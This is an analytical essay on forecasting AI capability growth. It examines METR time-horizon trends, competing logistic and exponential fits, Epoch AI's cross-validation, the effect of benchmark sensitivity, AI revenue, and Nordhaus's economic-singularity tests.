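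Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic greatly changed those estimates. Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7-fold speed-up from it, which put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although it was behind on most other measures. Their own model had implied less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive.

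When a measurement is this surprising, either it or the model may be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3, which would make AI's share smaller still and much closer to the model's prediction. Lifland and colleagues mostly accepted METR's central estimate and looked for faults in their own model. They all came to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress, and put the chance that AI will automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

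They checked this with several simpler methods, which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker support than it appears, because the methods share much of their evidence. One extrapolates the speedup that staff report from using AI, another extrapolates the share of research tasks that Anthropic says it has automated, and METR's estimate also relies on Anthropic's internal data. If Anthropic is unusual, or its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates will be too early.

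### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

Almost all forecasts of human-level AI from this period are still unresolved. In Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), experts gave it a 50% chance of arriving around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey put the 50% date at 2061, and a separate survey in late 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), put it at 2060. Müller and Bostrom's date is earlier partly because their machine only had to do most jobs as well as a typical person, while Grace and colleagues' had to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

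In 2016, researchers estimated a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2025. This did not happen, but an event with a 10% chance does not happen nine times out of ten, so the outcome is very weak evidence of how well they forecast.

Other forecasts can be checked soon. The 2016 respondents expected AI to be able to replace truck drivers by 2027. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. The AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman AI researcher will have been too early if none exists by the end of 2027. That test is better than most, but people may still dispute the result because companies are unlikely to test the AI by having it replace all their human researchers.

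### Why some forecasts did better

Forecasters with a measured trend usually did better than those who relied on judgment alone. Steinhardt's forecasts improved within a year, once he had seen scores change, and the AI Digest respondents who gave poor forecasts for Cybench often had not extrapolated at all. But forecasters still had to decide which period to measure the trend over. In early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and new ones, which proved too low. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%, when it was closer to one from 10% to 20%.

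Narrow questions produce more consistent answers than broad ones. In 2016, researchers' predicted date for AI that could sort unfamiliar images varied by about six years depending on how Grace and colleagues worded the question, while their date for human-level AI varied by 77 years. They gave 2061 for machines that could do every task better than people but 2138 for machines that could do every job, though the two are almost the same thing. In 2023 the gap was still about 70 years. Even among people asked only about tasks, those who named a year gave a date 17 years away, while those who gave the probability of reaching that level by fixed years implied a date 34 years away. If respondents had a worked-out view of when human-level AI would arrive, their answers would not have depended so much on the wording.

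Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, suggests that worldview matters too. A former journalist who dismissed worries about AI in 2015, he now trusts the people who took them seriously. He cites how accurately Cotra and another forecaster, Peter Wildeford, predicted 2025. However, he chose these examples after seeing the results, and he works for Open Philanthropy, which has long supported that community. The AI Digest survey is a better test because it scored all respondents. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better on the 2025 questions than those who expected it later.

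Forecasts of AI's use in the world have been both too high and too low. Hinton and Musk expected it to spread through medicine and transport far faster than it did. The AI Digest respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and the figure was about 0.6%. But they badly underestimated revenue, forecasting a combined $16 billion a year for OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company xAI, when the outcome was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure explains part of the error, but revenue also grew 4.8-fold in a year when many expected it to double or triple. Spending on AI infrastructure is also likely to exceed an aggressive forecast. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted $520 billion for 2026, and Matthews puts the likely total at $650–700 billion.

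AI revenue exceeded forecasts, while whole professions changed much less than predicted. This may be because a company can subscribe to a chatbot in an afternoon, but a hospital that wants to replace its radiologists needs regulators' approval, someone to accept liability, and machines that can do the whole job. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by 2026, and he considers them right so far.

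## Evidence for and against exponential growth

Forecasters have done better by extending a measured trend than by relying on judgment alone, but this works only while the trend lasts. Anyone testing whether AI grows exponentially first has to know which results would show that it doesn't.

### What each claim rules out

If time horizons grow exponentially, their doubling time can't keep getting longer or shorter. If growth is superexponential, the doubling time can't settle at a constant value. If horizons follow a logistic curve, no model's horizon can exceed the curve's ceiling.

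It takes time to tell whether horizons are doubling every 3.6 months or every seven months, because the measurements are imprecise. The estimate of one model's horizon is typically off by a factor of about two, so the ratio between two models' horizons is typically off by a factor of about 2.7. After a year, horizons growing at the two rates would differ by a factor of three, which is barely more than the error. After two years they would differ by a factor of nine, and comparing two models would usually show which rate was right. With data on many models, the difference could be detected sooner.

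The claim that whole models improve exponentially can't be tested until someone chooses a scale, because the same ranking of models fits steady, slowing and exponential growth. The claim that growth will stay exponential as long as researchers keep having new ideas is also hard to test, because its supporters can explain any slowdown by saying that the ideas ran out.

### A logistic curve fitted to METR's data

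In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a curve about to level off fits METR's data at least as well as an exponential. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models in METR's original data that had advanced the state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which gains shrink from one period to the next, fell on 6 June 2025.

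They also proposed a reason for the slowdown. In their account, a model's time horizon *h* depends on two technologies:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r).

*b* is the ability of the base model, and *r* is what the model gains from training to reason before it answers, which is zero for models without such training. Each follows a logistic curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Ge and colleagues multiply *b* and *r* because reasoning builds on what the base model can already do.

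In the fitted formula, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and reasoning ability would pass its own in June 2026. Growth in reasoning ability took over as growth in base ability slowed, so together they looked like a single exponential. The formula gives nearly the same horizons as METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

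Ge and colleagues prove that a simplified version, with several logistic curves multiplied together, behaves this way. If two quantities each double every year, their product quadruples. When one levels off, the product only doubles, and when both have, it stops growing. The doubling time here can only get longer, whereas METR's fell from about seven months to about four. Growth in the formula Ge and colleagues fitted can speed up for a while because the 1 in the brackets means that reasoning contributes almost nothing while *r* is small, then raises the growth rate as it becomes important.

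To compare the curves, they calculated how far each one was from METR's horizons, squared the differences and averaged them. The last column gives the square root of that average, in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
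| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The last row shows why this table should be read with caution. If γ₂ is close to zero, the two-part exponential becomes a plain exponential like METR's, so with the right settings its error could be as low as 340. Its error was more than eight times as high because Ge and colleagues chose the settings of their two-part curves to predict which tasks each model would solve. They chose settings to minimise the error in this table only for the single logistic curve, and they acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. They also tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it, which favours curves with more adjustable settings.

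Measuring errors in minutes also gives the newest models most of the influence on the fit. Suppose a curve puts GPT-4's horizon at 10.8 minutes instead of 5.4, and GPT-5's at 124 minutes instead of 138. The GPT-4 estimate is off by a factor of two and the GPT-5 estimate by only 10%, but the squared errors are 29 and 196, so the GPT-5 error counts 6.7 times as much. METR measures errors in logarithms, which makes the GPT-4 error count about 42 times as much as the GPT-5 error.

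Fitting the logarithms of these time horizons works better, because METR's estimates become less certain as the horizons get longer. The 95% interval for GPT-5 ran from 68 to 281 minutes, so a curve that typically passes within five minutes of the points is partly fitting noise.

### Where the ceiling was

METR rejected a logistic curve because its measurements showed no sign of slowing growth, and data from the early part of such a curve can't determine where it will level off. An exponential also fit the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

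Only three of Ge and colleagues' 15 models (Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) came out after June 2025. Even if these count as data from the right-hand side, three noisy points can't determine the ceiling. The next table shows three curves that all pass exactly through METR's original horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (56 minutes) and GPT-5 (138 minutes).

| Ceiling | Horizon in November 2025 | Horizon in November 2026 |
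|---|---|---|
| 200 minutes | 174 minutes | 199 minutes |
| 1,000 minutes | 231 minutes | 12 hours |
| None (exponential) | 245 minutes | 30 hours |

The highest and lowest curves differed by a factor of 1.4 in November 2025, less than the usual error on one model, and by a factor of nine a year later.

Ge and colleagues don't state their ceiling as a number, but a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, reports METR's horizons for the record-setting models on either side of June 2025 as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4. The curve's height at the inflection point was therefore roughly 100 minutes, which puts its ceiling at about 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes.

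Claude Opus 4.5 scored 289 minutes two months before the paper appeared, but its confidence interval started at 110 minutes, so its true time horizon could have been below the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6's interval started at 5.3 hours, which put all of it above the ceiling. METR had changed its tasks by then, and the change raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives about 5.2 hours, still slightly below the interval. By November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person a working week, about twelve times as long as the ceiling allows.

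The two-part formula lasted longer, but it too predicted levelling off soon after July 2026, and four months later horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months. Ge and colleagues had allowed for this, saying that new breakthroughs could keep growth exponential. They also called continued exponential growth plausible and said they aimed to show how fragile the existing forecasts were. Testing whether breakthroughs sustain exponential growth would require defining a breakthrough in advance, because otherwise the only evidence that one occurred would be the growth itself.

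### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Testing how well curves predict results they weren't fitted to is a fairer way to compare them. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML's machine-learning tasks.

Three of the eight curves were made of straight lines: a single line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a line that could change slope at a date chosen from the data. The other five bent upwards, from a very gentle curve to a hyperbola. Epoch AI fitted the curves to the logarithms of time horizons, so a straight line there means exponential growth and an upward bend means superexponential growth.

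The method, called expanding-window cross-validation, imitates a forecaster who sees results arrive over time.

1. Take only the early models, for example those released before June 2024 for the ECI.
2. Fit each curve to them.
3. Extend each curve and measure how badly it predicts the models of the next six months.
4. Add the next model to the early ones, fit every curve again and repeat until the data run out.
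5. Average each curve's errors. The curve with the smallest average predicted best.

Suppose a measure stands at 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 at six-month intervals. A straight line fitted to the first four values predicts 4 for the fifth, an error of 1. A quadratic curve, which can bend, makes the same prediction because the first four values lie on a straight line. Fitted to the first five values, the line predicts 5.8 for the sixth and the quadratic predicts 6.8. The true value is 7, so the average error over the two predictions is 1.1 for the line and 0.6 for the quadratic. If the underlying trend had stayed straight, the quadratic might have fitted a bend to noise and done worse. An extra parameter therefore improves predictions only if it captures a pattern that continues.

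Epoch AI also tried predicting just the next model, and everything up to three, nine or twelve months ahead. It then checked whether another curve would have won each comparison if it removed one model at a time or, for daily data, a tenth of the days.

Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several of the upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, but Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to reliably detect a change of pace.

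For time horizons, the best-performing curve is one exponential followed by a faster one. This is good evidence against a single constant doubling time since 2023, and weaker evidence against growth that keeps speeding up. It is little evidence for or against a future plateau, because none of the eight curves could level off. The people who proposed dividing the data at the arrival of reasoning models also already knew that progress had sped up then, which gave this curve an advantage that cross-validation can't remove.

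Later measurements help distinguish a faster exponential from continuing acceleration. *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year in February 2026, or one doubling every 3.6 months. METR's November update gives the same doubling time. If growth were strongly superexponential, the doubling time should have fallen noticeably in those nine months. The two estimates share some data, so the comparison could miss a small change.

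The superexponential curve in *AI 2027* has already failed. In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's posts noted that the curve reached four hours at an 80% success rate by the end of that year, while GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes. According to Todd, Opus 4.6 was at only about one hour in February 2026. The *AI 2027* team later found that it had drawn the curve wrongly, so the failure counts against that curve more than against superexponential growth in general.

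### Whether sharper tests caused the acceleration of 2024

Growth in both the ECI and METR's time horizons sped up in 2024, but Lewis suspects that the two measures share a fault, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024 onwards, just as developers were building models that are good at those things. A small gain in ability raises scores more on these benchmarks than on older ones.

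Suppose ability rises by one unit a year. In the first year, researchers use a less sensitive test with a slope of 0.5, and the score goes from 50% to 62%. In the second year, they use a more sensitive test with a slope of 1, and the score goes from 50% to 73%. An analyst who gives both tests the average slope of 0.75 will calculate a gain of 0.67 units in the first year and 1.33 in the second, so progress will seem to have doubled even though ability rose by the same amount each year.

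METR's method is open to this error because it fits one curve to each model's results on short and long tasks together. The ECI corrects for differences in slope, but only if every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape.

Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones, or about twice as steep if the calculation omits a step that pulls all slopes towards zero. His idea also fits Epoch AI's results. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark with a rather shallow slope that never changed. Only one benchmark in the mathematics index is from before 2024. Its slope is 30–40% less steep than the others, and the index seems to bend less than the ECI.

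He calls this far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks may distinguish better between models, and the ECI may correctly account for that. Very easy or very hard benchmarks may also appear to distinguish poorly between models because most models score near 100% or near zero on them.

Epoch AI's alternative explanation for the WeirdML results is that developers haven't concentrated on training models for its conditions, which allow only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. To test the two explanations, researchers could follow a single coding benchmark that stays equally sharp over time. If progress on it also speeds up in 2024, sharper tests can't be the cause. They could also build an index of skills that developers ignore, using sharper tests for the later years. An apparent acceleration in that index would support Lewis's explanation over Epoch AI's, which doesn't predict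 one.

Lewis considered recalculating the ECI with only older or only newer benchmarks but decided against it because the index has so little data that even a real acceleration might disappear. For time horizons, METR could recalculate the trend using only the longer tasks, or fit separate slopes to the short and long task collections.

Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis gives every task the same slope, so it can't show whether differences in slope shaped the trend. It does show that the conversion into hours had little effect on the trend. They estimated each model's ability directly from its passes and failures, without converting the result back into hours, and the estimates followed the logarithm of METR's horizons almost exactly.

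Sharper tests could explain one change of pace more easily than several. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and the latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Sharper tests could explain all of these changes only if METR had moved to sharper tasks repeatedly. It did add a collection of much longer tasks in November 2026, so the same problem could have returned. Nguyen and Fithian warn against assuming that difficulty rises with the time humans need on such tasks in the same way as on shorter ones.

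### Cost, release dates and training for the test

Time horizons could also grow because companies spend more on each task. METR limits how much text a model may produce during a task, but it checks that the limit was generous enough for each model, so newer models may use more computing power than older ones. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, covers whether progress comes from the rising cost of running models.

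At the current pace, the length of tasks that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, or about 3.3 times a year. If spending per task grew tenfold a year, and spending ten times as much let a model finish tasks twice as long, one of those yearly doublings would come from spending. At constant cost, the doubling time would be about five months.

Growth that depends on spending must end by the time AI costs more than the people it replaces. In early 2026, AI was still far cheaper than people for short tasks. Todd estimated that AI could do a one-hour coding job for $0.30, compared with $30 for a person. But if spending on such a job grew tenfold a year, it would reach the human cost in two years. Falling prices would delay that point, since AI of a fixed ability has been getting at least five times cheaper each year.

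Frequent releases can also make progress look faster. Lewis imagines that Anthropic already has a far better model than anyone else and plans to release it on 1 January 2027. If the company releases a hundred small upgrades first, a chart of how many times the record has been broken will show an unprecedented burst of progress. If it releases nothing until that day, the same chart will show a slowdown, even though the final model is the same.

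Epoch AI allowed for this by also connecting successive records with a line and using the line's value on each day, so that a month with five releases counts no more than a month with one. Its conclusions didn't change. This correction can't account for a shorter delay between finishing a model and releasing it. If companies cut that delay from eight months to two, public models would make a one-time gain of six months of progress.

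Developers may also train on tasks like METR's, which would make a model's measured horizon overstate its progress on other work. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, mainly hacking contests and machine-learning jobs. Passing one or two more would noticeably raise a model's horizon. The essay doesn't accuse companies of training for the chart itself, but notes that OpenAI has openly worked on these skills for its coding models.

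### Revenue and the price of computing

Lewis thinks economic figures may be the least bad measure of AI, because they have proper units and people already know why money and jobs matter.

Revenue has grown at least exponentially. By Todd's figures, the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and the total grows faster as the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of it. The total can therefore look superexponential even if each company grows at a constant rate. For example, if one company starts with $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold a year, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold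 in the third.

Todd suggested watching whether Anthropic could keep growing as fast once it had overtaken OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, but he doubted that growth rate could last because there wasn't enough computing power to serve so many customers.

Todd also watches the price of computing, because companies would bid up the price of AI chips if AI could do a well-paid person's job. He estimated that a leading AI chip cost about $2 an hour to rent and could run about ten AI workers at GPT-5's level. Computing had been getting about 30% cheaper each year, but in early 2026 its price rose 30% in four months. He didn't know whether this was the start of a trend.

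### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked how people could tell from ordinary statistics that computing was about to make economic growth explode. The answer depends mainly on how easily machines can replace labour, which economists express as the elasticity of substitution, *e*. In a standard model of the economy,

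capital's income / labour's income = c · (K/L)^((e−1)/e),

where *K* is the amount of capital, including computers, *L* is the amount of labour and *c* is a constant.

Suppose capital earns 40% of all income, labour earns 60%, and the amount of capital per worker quadruples. If *e* is 2, machines replace people easily, so the ratio of capital's income to labour's doubles and labour's share falls to 43%. If *e* is 0.5, machines are a poor substitute, so the ratio falls to a quarter of its original value and labour's share rises to 86%, because the work only people can do has become the bottleneck.

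Growth can explode only if machines replace labour easily enough. If they do, the economy no longer depends on the number of workers, which grows slowly, and can expand as fast as it builds machines. Before that happens, productivity growth should speed up, capital should grow faster than output, and labour's share of income should fall as capital's share rises. Nordhaus looked for such signs and concluded that a singularity was not near. Capital's share had been rising, as expected, but productivity growth had not sped up.

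American output per hour has grown by about 2.1% a year on average since the late 1940s, so it doubles roughly every 33 years. This is also exponential growth, so Nordhaus's test depends on whether the growth rate rises.

Lewis wrote in August 2026 that any effect of AI on employment was still hard to discern, although AI companies' revenue and investment were growing roughly exponentially. Todd considers AI's effect on GDP small so far. GDP could also rise without AI proving useful, because building data centres counts as output either way.

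Labour's share of income in the United States fits the theory better, because it has been falling for decades. But the decline began long before language models, and large profits at companies that sell scarce chips can also lower the share, even if no machine has replaced a worker.

The economy responds slowly, so these economic figures are weak evidence about what AI can do. They are much stronger evidence that AI has not yet made the economy as a whole grow explosively. Lewis points out that coding agents have already changed the way many programmers work. Yet METR's studies of programmers found effects ranging from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speed-up while time horizons rose from about one hour to five.

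### Five tests

Forecasts made before the results are known are the hardest to adjust afterwards, and several could be checked in 2026. By November, the best models had exceeded the long-run trend, Cotra's January forecast and the ceiling of Ge and colleagues' logistic curve. The table compares this test with four others.

| Test | Would support exponential growth | Would refute it | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
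| Forecasts fixed in advance | New models land near an exponential that someone published earlier | New models fall further and further below it | Horizons passed the old exponential; the forecast of a plateau failed |
| Measures that share no tasks | Several measures with real units each keep a constant doubling time | Only one does, or they change pace whenever their tests change | Three of Epoch AI's four measures sped up, but sharper tests may explain part of this |
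| Tasks nobody trained for | The length of unfamiliar tasks that models can finish keeps doubling | It grows slowly while horizons on familiar tasks double | WeirdML improved without speeding up; models got better at tasks of judgment, but nobody can calculate a doubling time |
| Constant cost | Horizons keep doubling with the same budget for every task | They stop growing once the budget is fixed | Undecided, because METR's chart doesn't hold cost constant |
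| Output in the world | The amount of useful work AI does keeps doubling | Horizons double for years while that amount hardly grows | AI revenue grew at least exponentially; AI had little visible effect on GDP or employment; OpenAI's and Google's own figures were far below Naam's extrapolations |
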